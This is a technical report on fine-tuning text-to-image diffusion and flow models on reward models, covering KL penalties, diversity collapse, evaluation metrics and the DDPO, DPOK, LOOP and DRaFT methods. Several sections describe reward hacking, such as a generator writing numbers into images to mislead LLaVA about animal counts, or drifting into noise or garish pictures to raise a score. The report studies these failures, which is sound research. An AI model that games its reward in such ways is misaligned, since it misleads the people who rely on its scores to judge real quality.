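# Fine-tuning image generators on a reward while keeping them close to the base model

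## Image generators, rewards and what it means to drift from the base model

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Imagen, is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture to fit a written prompt. Developers first train the network on a very large set of captioned images. The result is the base model, which imitates its training pictures, including the mediocre ones. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, a survey by Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), lists the usual complaints: wrong counts and colours, blur and visible defects, and violent or explicit content that the prompt did not ask for.

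Many developers therefore add a second stage of training, in which they adjust the generator so that its images score higher on a reward model. A reward model is a program, usually another neural network, that scores an image together with its prompt. The score only approximates what people want from a picture. If the generator is optimized too strongly, the score keeps rising after the pictures have stopped improving, and the generator may end up making nearly the same picture every time. Most methods therefore also try to keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model. They differ in what they measure to do this and in how strongly they constrain the model.

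### How noise becomes an image

Training starts by spoiling good images. The training program takes a picture, draws a random value for every pixel, and blends the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · image

At t = 0 the blend xₜ is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished image. In a flow model, the network receives xₜ and t and predicts image − noise, the direction in which the blend should move to become the image. This prediction is called the velocity, v. (Many papers put the image at t = 0 instead, which flips the sign of v.) Many images could lie behind the same blend, so the network learns the average direction over them. Near t = 0 this average points toward a blurry image, while near t = 1 there is little doubt about which image lies behind the blend.

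To make a new picture, the sampler starts from fresh noise and takes small steps of length h:

x at time t + h = xₜ + h · v(xₜ, t)

The network makes a new prediction at every step, and the blur gradually resolves into one picture. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) used 40 steps. At any time t, xₜ + (1 − t) · v gives a one-step guess at the finished image, and some fine-tuning methods score that guess instead of the finished image.

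Diffusion models, the older family, usually predict the noise in the blend instead of the velocity, and they blend image and noise in different proportions. Simple algebra converts one prediction into the other, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues write both families as a single equation. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end.

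A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the network takes as input along with xₜ and t, so the velocity becomes v(xₜ, t, prompt). Some research models use a class label such as "goldfish" or "school bus" instead of a sentence. Each label has a learned vector, which the network takes as input in place of the text vectors.

Samplers come in two sorts. A deterministic sampler follows the velocity and nothing else. It solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v dt, and the starting noise fixes the picture completely. A noisy sampler solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE): at each step it adds a little fresh noise and, to make up for it, takes away a little more of the noise already there. On the straight path above, the network's estimate of that noise is n = x − t · v, and the equation reads

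dx = ( v − σ(t)² · n / (2(1 − t)) ) dt + σ(t) dB

Here σ(t) sets the amount of fresh noise and dB is a small random push. Setting σ to zero gives back the ODE. The choice of σ(t) changes individual paths but not the probability distribution of xₜ at any t, provided the network is perfect and the steps are infinitely small. In practice the distributions can differ. The base model of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues scored 28.3 without added noise and 24.2 under a very noisy schedule on CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt. Many reinforcement learning methods still need noise because they adjust the probability of each step, which they can't do if the step is deterministic.

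Most users also switch on classifier-free guidance when they sample. The sampler computes the velocity twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided velocity = (1 + w) · v(x, t, prompt) − w · v(x, t)

A larger guidance weight w makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. As Domingo-Enrich and colleagues concede, it is generally unclear what distribution a guided model samples from, which complicates any theory that compares a fine-tuned distribution with a base one.

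LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the base model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to them, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 addition has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Switching the addition off restores the base model exactly, so a program that compares the fine-tuned model with the base model throughout training needs only one copy of the large network in memory.

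### What the rewards measure

The LAION aesthetic score comes from a small network trained on human ratings to predict how highly people would rate a picture's looks. The network's input is a list of numbers (features) that CLIP computes from the picture. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar features. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so a picture of a sunset gets the same score whether the prompt was "a sunset" or "a plate of sushi".

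ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 do read the prompt, and each learned from people's choices between images made for the same prompt. For the first of them, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs. Their network builds on BLIP, another image-and-text model, and gives each image a score f. The training loss for a pair is

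log( 1 + exp( f(worse) − f(better) ) )

which is small when the better image scores well above the worse one. On test prompts the network picked the human favourite in 65.1% of pairs, against 54.8% for CLIP similarity and 57.4% for the aesthetic score. That sounds poor until one sees that the researchers agreed with one another only 71.2% of the time. The score works best on nearly finished pictures: when Xu and colleagues applied it to one-step guesses in a 40-step diffusion run, the guesses all scored low up to step 15, and good and bad pictures separated clearly only after step 30.

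PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. PickScore's data came from users of a public image-generation web app, and HPSv2's came from comparisons among the outputs of several generators.

GenEval and text-rendering accuracy measure whether a picture matches its prompt, not how appealing it looks. GenEval's prompts ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions ("a zebra to the right of a fire hydrant"), and an object detector checks the picture for them. For text rendering, the prompt asks for a sign or label with certain words, and a text-recognition program (OCR) reads the picture. The score falls as the number of character edits needed to turn the recognised text into the requested text increases. Neither check gives a usable gradient (a direction in which to change the pixels), so methods that need one cannot use these checks directly.

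All of these rewards miss some obvious defects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with an obvious defect, such as a duplicated limb or a warped tennis racket. ImageReward gave the clean image the higher score in 66% of the pairs, HPS in 53%, and the aesthetic score in 42%, which is worse than chance. A reward based on the object detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

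### The objective and its exact optimum

For a fixed prompt, write b(x) for the probability that the base model makes image x, p(x) for the fine-tuned model's probability, and r(x) for the reward. The standard goal is to make the following as large as possible:

average of r(x) under p − β · KL(p, b)

KL(p, b) = sum over all x of p(x) · log( p(x) / b(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the fine-tuned model puts probability where the base model puts little. The penalty weight β is the number of reward points subtracted per unit of divergence. The divergence can stay small even when the fine-tuned model loses much of what the base model makes. If it drops half and keeps the rest in proportion, then p(x)/b(x) = 2 for everything it still makes, and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If it drops nine tenths, the divergence is still only about 2.3.

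The best p has an exact formula, and a short argument gives it; Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) obtain it with Lagrange multipliers in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. Raise p(x) slightly for one image, and the objective changes at the rate r(x) − β · log(p(x)/b(x)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every image, since otherwise shifting probability from an image with a low rate to one with a high rate would still improve matters. So r(x) − β · log(p(x)/b(x)) is a constant, and solving for p gives

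q(x) = b(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This q is the tilted distribution: the base distribution, with each image reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Two images with equal rewards keep the relative frequency they had in the base model. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z absorbs it. Stretching the reward does matter, and β = 1 therefore means one thing for GenEval, which runs from 0 to 1, and another for ImageReward, on which the six generators that Xu and colleagues compared averaged between −1.24 and 0.26 on real users' prompts. Some papers leave the penalty alone and multiply the reward by a scale λ instead. The optimum is the same when λ = 1/β.

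One can sample from the tilted distribution q without any training, by drawing images from the base model and keeping each with probability exp((r(x) − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward. The kept images follow q exactly, but Anil and colleagues point out that almost none are kept when β is small. Fine-tuning instead trains the network to approximate q, so no images need to be discarded. However, there is no practical way to compute the probability that a diffusion model gives to a finished image, so the divergence between the two models' distributions of final images cannot be computed either. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes the usual substitute, a sum of divergences over the sampling steps.

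### A worked example

For example, a base model might make three kinds of image for a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.70 · 1 = 0.70, 0.25 · e = 0.68 and 0.05 · e³ = 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 2.38, gives new probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The table repeats the calculation for other penalty weights. Its last column shows the chance that two images drawn at random are of different kinds, which is a crude measure of diversity.

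| Penalty weight | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL | Chance that two images differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| β = 3 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 | 0.20 |
| no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

With no penalty, the best generator produces only C, because any probability left on A or B lowers the average reward. The penalty makes this a poor choice. At β = 1, full collapse onto C gives a reward of 3 and a divergence penalty of 3.00, for a net value of about zero. The unchanged base model nets 0.40, and the tilted distribution nets 0.87.

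The last column shows that mild pressure raises diversity in this example, because the base model was making kind A most of the time. Only stronger pressure destroys diversity. A model can move away from the base model without losing diversity, so a penalty on distance from the base model controls diversity only indirectly.

### Collapse with a perfect reward, hacking with a flawed one

Diversity collapse, where a generator loses its variety, can happen even when the reward is accurate. In the example, C may really be three times as good as B, but the generator still ends up making only C, because without a penalty, training maximises only the average reward, and variety doesn't add to it. A real generator can collapse further, from a single kind of picture to a single image, since rewards are rarely tied and one image has the top score. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) treats this collapse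 as a problem in its own right and looks for remedies within KL-penalised training. A Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability on one point.

Under the definition in *GARDO* (2025), reward hacking occurs when a model that is best by the measured reward, which stands in for the true reward, does worse than the base model by the true reward. To see this in the example, suppose C scores 3 only for its lurid colours and people would actually give it −1. The base model's true average is then 0.20. It falls to 0.18 at β = 3, −0.14 at β = 1 and −0.81 at β = 0.5, while the measured reward rises exactly as before. A strong penalty limits the damage by limiting all change, because the formula treats deserved and undeserved scores alike.

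Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of by denoising, on the HPS reward. Its HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but object placement and fidelity to the prompt got worse, and the pictures turned garish. Training on a reward from an object detector produced plain scenes with the object in the middle, and lower aesthetic and preference scores. Combining the two rewards reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them. *GARDO* reports the same pattern for text rendering, where the letters became more legible but the picture around them deteriorated.

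A better reward model would cure the hacking. It would do nothing for the collapse.

### The yardsticks and what each one misses

DreamSim is a network trained to match human judgments of how similar two images look. To compute DreamSim diversity, one generates many images for the same prompt, takes DreamSim's unit-length feature vector z for each, and averages the distance 1 − z·z′ over all pairs. The result is zero when every image is the same. The measure does not measure quality, so a generator that makes bad but varied images scores well. It also misses a shift that all the images share. If every picture turns into a watercolour, for example, the distances between them may hardly change. Papers compute DreamSim diversity in different ways and on different scales. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report 56.5 for their base model, while Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based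 Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, report 0.302 for theirs.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two populations of images. An image-recognition network turns every picture into features, and the formula compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features in each population:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

A lower FID means that two sets of images are closer. FID is traditionally used to measure quality by comparing generated images with real photographs, but Passaro and colleagues use it to measure drift by comparing them with the base model's own images. Drift isn't necessarily bad, because a model can't improve without changing. FID also predicts human preferences poorly. In 2023 Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by eye and found that FID's ranking had a correlation of 0.09 with theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement;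 ImageReward, on the same set of photo captions, reached 0.77. They did the judging themselves and compared only six models, but the gap is wide. FID values also depend on the number of images. In that comparison, which used 30,000 images, they ranged from about 11 to 26, whereas Passaro and colleagues, who use 64 images per prompt and a different reference, mostly get values above 100.

CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's features for the picture and for the prompt. It detects missing subjects, but it is poor at detecting wrong counts or left-right positions, and it measures little of how good the picture looks.

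Held-out rewards are reward models that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only to check the result. If the trained score rises and the held-out ones fall, something has gone wrong. If the held-out scores don't fall, that is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because reward models share components and tendencies. The aesthetic score, for example, would not have flagged the garish HPS-trained pictures, since it rose along with HPS. Two held-out rewards can also disagree. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), training on GenEval raised CLIPScore, which the paper takes as evidence against hacking, but PickScore fell slightly late in training. The paper attributes this to PickScore also reflecting how pictures look, while GenEval rewards simple, unambiguous pictures that its detector recognises easily. Passaro and colleagues note that every score of this type judges one image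 at a time, so a model that makes the same excellent picture for every random seed gets an excellent average.

### Why a single point cannot rank two methods

Every fine-tuning method has at least one setting that trades reward against closeness to the base model, such as β, λ or the point at which training stops. Plotting reward against diversity for a range of values of that setting gives a reward-diversity curve. The table above contains the data for one such curve, for the three-kind generator, in the columns for mean reward and the chance that two images differ.

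In the table, the same method gets a reward of 2.74 with a diversity of 0.20 at β = 0.5, and a reward of 1.55 with a diversity of 0.66 at β = 1. If two papers each reported one of these results, they would look like two different methods, the first stronger and the second gentler.

A fair comparison of methods holds one quantity fixed. Passaro and colleagues compare diversity and drift at the first checkpoint where each training run reaches a given reward. The curves for two methods may also cross, with one ahead under light pressure and the other under heavy pressure, so the better choice depends on how much reward the user needs. The guidance weight w has to stay fixed as well. Raising it after fine-tuning improves the match to the prompt and reduces diversity without further training, so two curves drawn at different guidance weights can differ for reasons unrelated to training.

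## DDPO and DPOK, reinforcement learning without and with a KL penalty

In May 2023, two groups independently published nearly the same method for training an image generator on a reward. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which has no KL penalty, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) adds a KL penalty. Both methods use reinforcement learning. The training program samples actions from the model, scores the outcome, and makes those actions more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad.

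### Denoising as a series of actions

Each step of a noisy sampler is a random draw. The network's output fixes a mean m for the next blend, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel (in Stable Diffusion, to every number in the latent). If y stands for the blend that results, then

log p(y | xₜ) = −|y − m|² / (2s²) + constant

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt, the time and xₜ, the action is y, and the policy is the network with its added noise. The reward is zero for every action except the last, for which it is the reward model's score for the finished image. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image because countless paths lead to it, but the probability of a single path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

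That is enough to train on. The average reward is a sum over all paths of P(path) · r(final image). Changing the network's weights changes P and leaves r alone, and the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. Since the log of a product is a sum,

∇(average reward) = average over sampled paths of [ r · Σₜ ∇log p(y | xₜ) ]

This policy gradient requires only the reward's value, not its gradient with respect to the image's pixels, so the reward can be a file size or an object count. Fan and colleagues considered computing gradients through the whole sampling path instead, but rejected this because it requires too much memory and is prone to numerical instability.

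For a single step, the gradient of log p is (y − m)/s² times the gradient of m, where y − m is the random noise the sampler added. The update moves the mean m toward y if the finished image scored well and away from y if it scored badly. The same score is applied to every step, but in a 50-step run the noise added at most steps had little to do with the outcome. The gradient estimate is therefore correct on average but very noisy, and training needs thousands of images.

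Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt, reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. It doesn't bias the gradient, because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own samples. The difference is the advantage A, which measures how much higher the image's reward is than the baseline. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, then subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.

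Black and colleagues also wanted several updates from each batch of images. After the first update, the images come from a model that is slightly out of date, and the correction is a ratio of probabilities:

ρ = p(y | xₜ) / p_old(y | xₜ)

If the two models drift apart, the ratio becomes erratic. DDPO therefore borrows the clipped objective of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each step, training maximises

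min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once an update has made a good action more likely by the factor 1 + ε, the gradient for that action is zero and there is nothing to gain from pushing further. DDPO sets ε to 0.0001, far below the usual values, and makes four updates per batch of 256 images. The clipping does matter: Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, removed it on three tasks and saw less stable training and lower final rewards.

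The clip in DDPO only limits how far the model moves from its state at the start of each round. Each round starts where the last one ended, and a run of 50,000 images has about 195 rounds. The clip therefore doesn't keep the model close to the base model over a full run, and no part of DDPO compares the two.

Black and colleagues trained the prediction produced by classifier-free guidance, using a weight of 4 in the form given earlier (5 in theirs). They also tested training without guidance on a simpler method, and the first round went just as well but later rounds deteriorated. They suspect that each update changed the network so that the guidance weight no longer suited it.

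### What DDPO optimised and where it broke

Black and colleagues first rewarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the JPEG file size of its pictures, which prompts can't control because captions rarely mention it. They trained one model to produce small files and another to produce large ones, using 398 animal names as prompts. They trained a third on the LAION aesthetic score, using 45 common animals. The small-file pictures lost their backgrounds and became smooth, while the large-file pictures filled with sharp edges and fine noise, which JPEG compresses badly. With the aesthetic reward, the model's output changed from photographs of animals to artistic drawings.

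The DDPO paper compares DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which generates images, gives the high scorers more weight, and retrains the model on them with the ordinary denoising loss. Reward-weighted regression ignores the individual denoising steps and relies on an approximation to the probability of the finished image. DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks for the same number of scored images. For the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. Universal guidance, which leaves the model unchanged and steers each sampling run with the reward's gradient, reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image instead of four seconds. The figures are averages over 50 images for this single prompt.

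A fourth reward measured whether the picture matched the prompt. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each picture in a sentence, and a language model compared the description with the prompt. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The base model never produced a correct picture for "a dolphin riding a bike". It would probably never have improved if trained on that prompt alone, since every attempt would have failed, but progress on other animals carried over to it. The model also improved on animals, objects and activities outside the training prompts.

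Nearly all of these pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward wasn't designed to encourage that. Black and colleagues suggest that either captioned pictures of animals doing chores are mostly cartoons, or LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. The style would be a side effect of improvement in the first case and a mild form of reward hacking in the second.

Two other runs clearly overoptimized the reward. The model trained to produce images with large file sizes eventually stopped drawing animals and produced noise. When prompts asked for a given number of animals, the model learned to write the number into the picture, which misled LLaVA about the count. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

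Black and colleagues had no automatic way to prevent over-optimization and said that no general-purpose method existed. Three years later, Lamba and colleagues still list this as an open problem. Black and colleagues chose checkpoints by eye, taking their example images from the last one in each run before the pictures began to deteriorate. This works only for defects that someone notices. A person who looks at one picture per prompt would not, for instance, notice a loss of variety.

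They defended the choice by citing a 2022 study of language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which suggests that a KL penalty may do no more than early stopping. An idealised case shows how that could be. Suppose each round of training multiplied every image's probability by exp(η · r), for some small η, and rescaled the results to add up to one. After n rounds the model would be

b(x) · exp( nη · r(x) ) / Z

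which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(nη). Training twice as long would be the same as halving the penalty weight. In the three-kind example, that is the move from β = 1 to β = 0.5, which cost most of the diversity. Real training departs from this ideal, since the images share one set of weights and each round samples only a few of them, so the equivalence is a reason to compare penalties with early stopping and no proof that they match.

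### DPOK's penalty, step by step

In place of the divergence between finished images, Fan and colleagues penalised the divergence at each sampling step. The base model, started from the same xₜ, would draw y from a Gaussian with its own mean m₀ and the same standard deviation s. The log of the ratio of the two densities at y is

( |y − m₀|² − |y − m|² ) / (2s²)

To get the KL divergence, average this over draws from the fine-tuned model. Each draw is y = m + s · z, where z is standard Gaussian noise, so the first square expands to |m − m₀|² + 2s · z·(m − m₀) + s²|z|². The last part cancels against the second square, the middle part averages to zero, and what remains is

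KL of one step = |m − m₀|² / (2s²)

The penalty is therefore easy to compute. At each step, the training program runs the base network on the same blend and squares the difference between the two means. With LoRA, running the base network only requires switching off the added weights. In a flow model, the means differ only because the velocities do, so the penalty becomes a weighted velocity anchor. Dividing by s² makes the penalty for a given shift larger at steps with little noise.

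Adding up the steps gives the path KL. Both models start from the same distribution of noise, so the starting point cancels out of the ratio of path probabilities, and the log of the remaining product is a sum of step terms. The path KL also splits another way:

path KL = KL of finished images + average KL between the routes to each image

The second term is never negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' finished images. Keeping the path KL small therefore keeps the distribution of finished images close to the base model's.

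The converse fails. Take a one-pixel image and a sampler with two steps, each adding noise of variance 1. The base model adds nothing else, so its final values have mean 0 and variance 2. A second model shifts the first step up by 1 and the second step down by 1. Its final values have exactly the same distribution, so the divergence between finished images is zero. The path KL is ½ + ½ = 1. The penalty charges for a detour that no one could detect in the pictures, and a model under such a penalty may forgo useful changes that would have cost little by the measure that matters. (The path penalty also has a different optimum from the tilted distribution, for reasons that a later section works out.)

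DPOK takes another shortcut when computing the penalty's gradient. Changing the network alters the penalty by changing both how much the fine-tuned and base models differ at a given blend and which blends the sampler visits. Fan and colleagues kept the gradient of the first effect and dropped that of the second to save computation, and reported that this already worked well. The update therefore pulls the model toward the base model at the blends the sampler visits, but doesn't steer sampling away from blends where the two models differ.

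In its main experiments, DPOK multiplied the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which is equivalent to β = 0.001 in this report's notation. In theory, that is a very light penalty. In the tilted distribution at this β, an image that scores 0.01 higher than another on ImageReward gains a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, in relative probability. Training ended after 20,000 images, presumably well before the model reached that distribution, so DPOK too stayed close to the base model partly because training stopped.

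### What the penalty bought

Fan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, separately for each of four prompts. The prompts described a green rabbit, a dog and a cat together, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. They compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of 20,000 images from the base model, with each image weighted by its reward. The supervised method had its own penalty on the squared difference between the fine-tuned and base models' predictions.

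DPOK scored higher on ImageReward than supervised fine-tuning for all four prompts. The supervised models also had lower aesthetic scores, which on some prompts fell below the base model's, and their images were often oversaturated. Eight people compared images from the two methods, 160 from each, and preferred DPOK's for both quality and match to the prompt. Fan and colleagues argue that supervised training does worse because it can only imitate the better images the base model already makes, while reinforcement learning scores new images as the model changes and applies the KL penalty to them too.

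DPOK tested the KL penalty on only the green rabbit prompt. Reinforcement learning without the penalty produced some rabbits with lurid colours and unnatural shapes, while ImageReward and the aesthetic score were both high when the penalty was included. In supervised training, the penalty repaired some of the same defects but lowered ImageReward considerably. A gentler variant, which adds a constant to every reward so that the images count more equally, did little for quality even when the constant was large.

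This test is weak support for the KL penalty because it used one prompt and 50 images per model, and compared only one penalty weight with no penalty. Fan and colleagues measured quality but not diversity, so we can't tell from this test whether the penalised model still produced varied images of rabbits.

For larger sets of prompts, DPOK used a tenth of the KL penalty weight and 50,000 images. The table gives averages over 30 images for each training prompt.

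| Training prompts | ImageReward, base | ImageReward, DPOK | Aesthetic, base | Aesthetic, DPOK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-COCO (photo captions) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench (test prompts) | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The aesthetic score, which was held out from training here, stayed steady while ImageReward rose. But the table has no row for training without the penalty, so we can't tell from it how much of that stability was due to the penalty. In a separate run on the prompt "Four roses", ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12, because the base model had been drawing bottles of a whiskey with that name.

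Black and colleagues ran DDPO without a penalty on almost the same four prompts as DPOK, with the same base model and reward, and it beat DPOK's published scores on every one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, although Gupta and colleagues cite DDPO's results as evidence that a KL term makes no difference to performance. Black and colleagues also trained a single model on all four prompts, used a learning rate 30 times as high, treated the rewards differently, and took DPOK's numbers from its paper. Their published comparison is at 20,000 scored images, and within 25,000 the aesthetic score for the wolves had begun to drop while training continued on ImageReward.

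### The same objective with a different estimator

In all these experiments the suspect for collapse is the unpenalised objective. Gupta and colleagues changed something else. Their method, LOOP (leave-one-out PPO), keeps DDPO's clipped ratio and has no KL penalty either, but it generates K images for each prompt and computes each image's advantage from the others in the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the other K − 1 images

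DDPO's running mean includes scores from earlier rounds, when the model was worse. The leave-one-out average comes entirely from the current round. (According to *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO likewise combine DDPO's formulation with group-based advantages; a later section covers the former.)

Gupta and colleagues trained all the weights of Stable Diffusion 2's denoising network, with three runs for each setting. The colour, shape and texture scores in the table were measured on new prompts using T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether the right object has the right attribute.

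| Method | Aesthetic | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| LOOP, K = 2 | 6.73 | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 |
| LOOP, K = 3 | 7.12 | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 |
| LOOP, K = 4 | 7.71 | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

With K = 2, LOOP generates twice as many images per prompt as DDPO but gains almost nothing, which surprised Gupta and colleagues. A rough calculation explains why. The leave-one-out estimate has about 1/(K − 1) times the variance of a single-image estimate that uses a perfectly accurate baseline. The paper's proof gives 1/K², which is too low. At K = 2, the second image only offsets the noise it adds to the baseline, so the variance is about the same. At K = 4, the variance falls to about a third.

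They then plotted reward against diversity for four aesthetic-score prompts: hippopotamus, octopus, snail and cheetah. They measured diversity as the average distance between the CLIP features of images in a batch. DDPO had the lowest diversity on all four prompts. LOOP with K = 4 had the highest reward and kept diversity high, and raising K improved both.

This shouldn't happen if the objective alone determines the loss of variety. The leave-one-out baseline for an image doesn't depend on that image, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. With small enough steps, both methods would follow the same path during training and have the same diversity whenever they had the same reward.

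Noise in the estimate could explain the difference. Suppose a generator makes two kinds of octopus that score equally well. The average reward is the same for any mix of the two, so the objective doesn't favor one mix over another. Under DDPO, the running mean lags behind while rewards are rising, so both kinds score above it. Whichever kind is sampled more often in a round is reinforced more, and the mix drifts at random, possibly until one kind has nearly disappeared. Under LOOP, images with equal scores have an advantage of zero, so the mix does not change. Gupta and colleagues attribute DDPO's lower reward to the lag, but they did not test whether it also accounts for the lost diversity.

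These results don't rule out the objective as a cause of lost diversity. Without a KL penalty, its optimum is still a single image, and even a noiseless estimator would reach it with enough training. LOOP's result applies to models stopped before that point, as they are in practice. It comes from only four prompts and one reward, with no held-out reward to check whether the varied, high-scoring images were any good. The comparison also gave both methods the same number of prompts, so LOOP at K = 4 learned from four times as many images.

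Even so, comparing runs with and without a KL penalty can show that the penalty preserves variety only if both use the same gradient estimator. An experiment in DPOK's appendix suggests that the estimator affects results. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", Fan and colleagues kept the KL penalty and added a second network that predicts the reward from the unfinished image, using its prediction as the baseline. ImageReward rose from 0.86 to 1.51 and the aesthetic score from 5.57 to 5.60. Neither they nor Gupta and colleagues varied the penalty and the estimator separately while measuring diversity at a fixed reward.

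## DRaFT, which sends the reward gradient back through the sampler

DDPO and DPOK use only the value of the reward, so they need tens of thousands of scored images to find which changes to the generator raise it. Most reward models are neural networks, though, so they can also supply a gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on that gradient in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Their method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), maximises the average reward without a KL penalty.

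### From the score back to the weights

For each update, the training program draws a prompt and some starting noise, runs a 50-step deterministic sampler, decodes the latent into an image and scores it. It then uses the chain rule to compute the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights, working back from the pixels through the decoder and the denoising steps. A small step in the direction of this gradient raises the score. Once the starting noise is fixed, the image is a differentiable function of the weights, so DRaFT needs neither step probabilities nor a noisy sampler.

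Number the steps from 1 to 50 and let xₖ be the blend that enters step k. For a flow model, the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights θ is

Σₖ g · J₅₀ · J₄₉ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁ · h · ∂v(xₖ)/∂θ

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the finished latent, h is the step length, and J = 1 + h · ∂v/∂x describes how a step's output responds to a small change in its input. Each term in the sum covers one use of the weights and has one factor of J for every later step, so the term for step 50 has none and the term for step 1 has 49.

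Memory is the first obstacle, and it was one reason Fan and colleagues rejected this approach for DPOK. Applying the chain rule requires the intermediate results inside the network, and 50 runs of a large network produce too many to store. Clark and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the latent that enters each step and recomputes everything else when the backward pass reaches that step. This takes extra computing time, but the full chain then fits in memory. LoRA reduces memory use further.

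### One algorithm with several settings

The gradient doesn't need to pass through every sampling step. DRaFT-K still runs all 50 steps to make the image, but it computes the gradient through only the last K. It treats the blend that enters those K steps as a constant, which keeps only the last K terms of the sum above.

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") refines the case K = 1. After making an image, the program adds back the small amount of noise that is present just before the last sampling step, using a fresh random sample. It denoises the result in one step, scores it, and computes the gradient through that single step. It does this n times and adds up the gradients. One finished image provides several training examples, so the 50-step sampling run, which takes the most computation, happens only once. With n = 2, Clark and colleagues found that training was about twice as efficient as with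 DRaFT-1, for about 10% more computation.

ReFL (reward feedback learning), an earlier method that Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, fits the same scheme. ReFL stops the sampler at a random late step, guesses the finished image in one step as xₜ + (1 − t) · v, and scores the guess. The stop has to be late because ImageReward's scores don't separate good guesses from bad ones earlier in the run. If ReFL always stops at the last step, it is identical to DRaFT-1.

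| Method | What the reward model scores | Network runs that the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | the finished image | all 50 |
| DRaFT-K | the finished image | the last K |
| DRaFT-LV | the finished image and n re-noised copies, each denoised in one step | one for each |
| ReFL | a one-step guess from a random step among the last 20 | the one that made the guess |

### Why long chains fail and a single step works

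Gradients grow with K because of the products of J in the formula. If every step enlarged a small change by 10%, 49 steps would enlarge it about a hundredfold. A generator that makes varied pictures can't avoid some enlargement, because the space of noise must contain places where a tiny shift switches the picture between two quite different layouts. The gradient at such a place is huge and is a poor guide to the effect of a real update.

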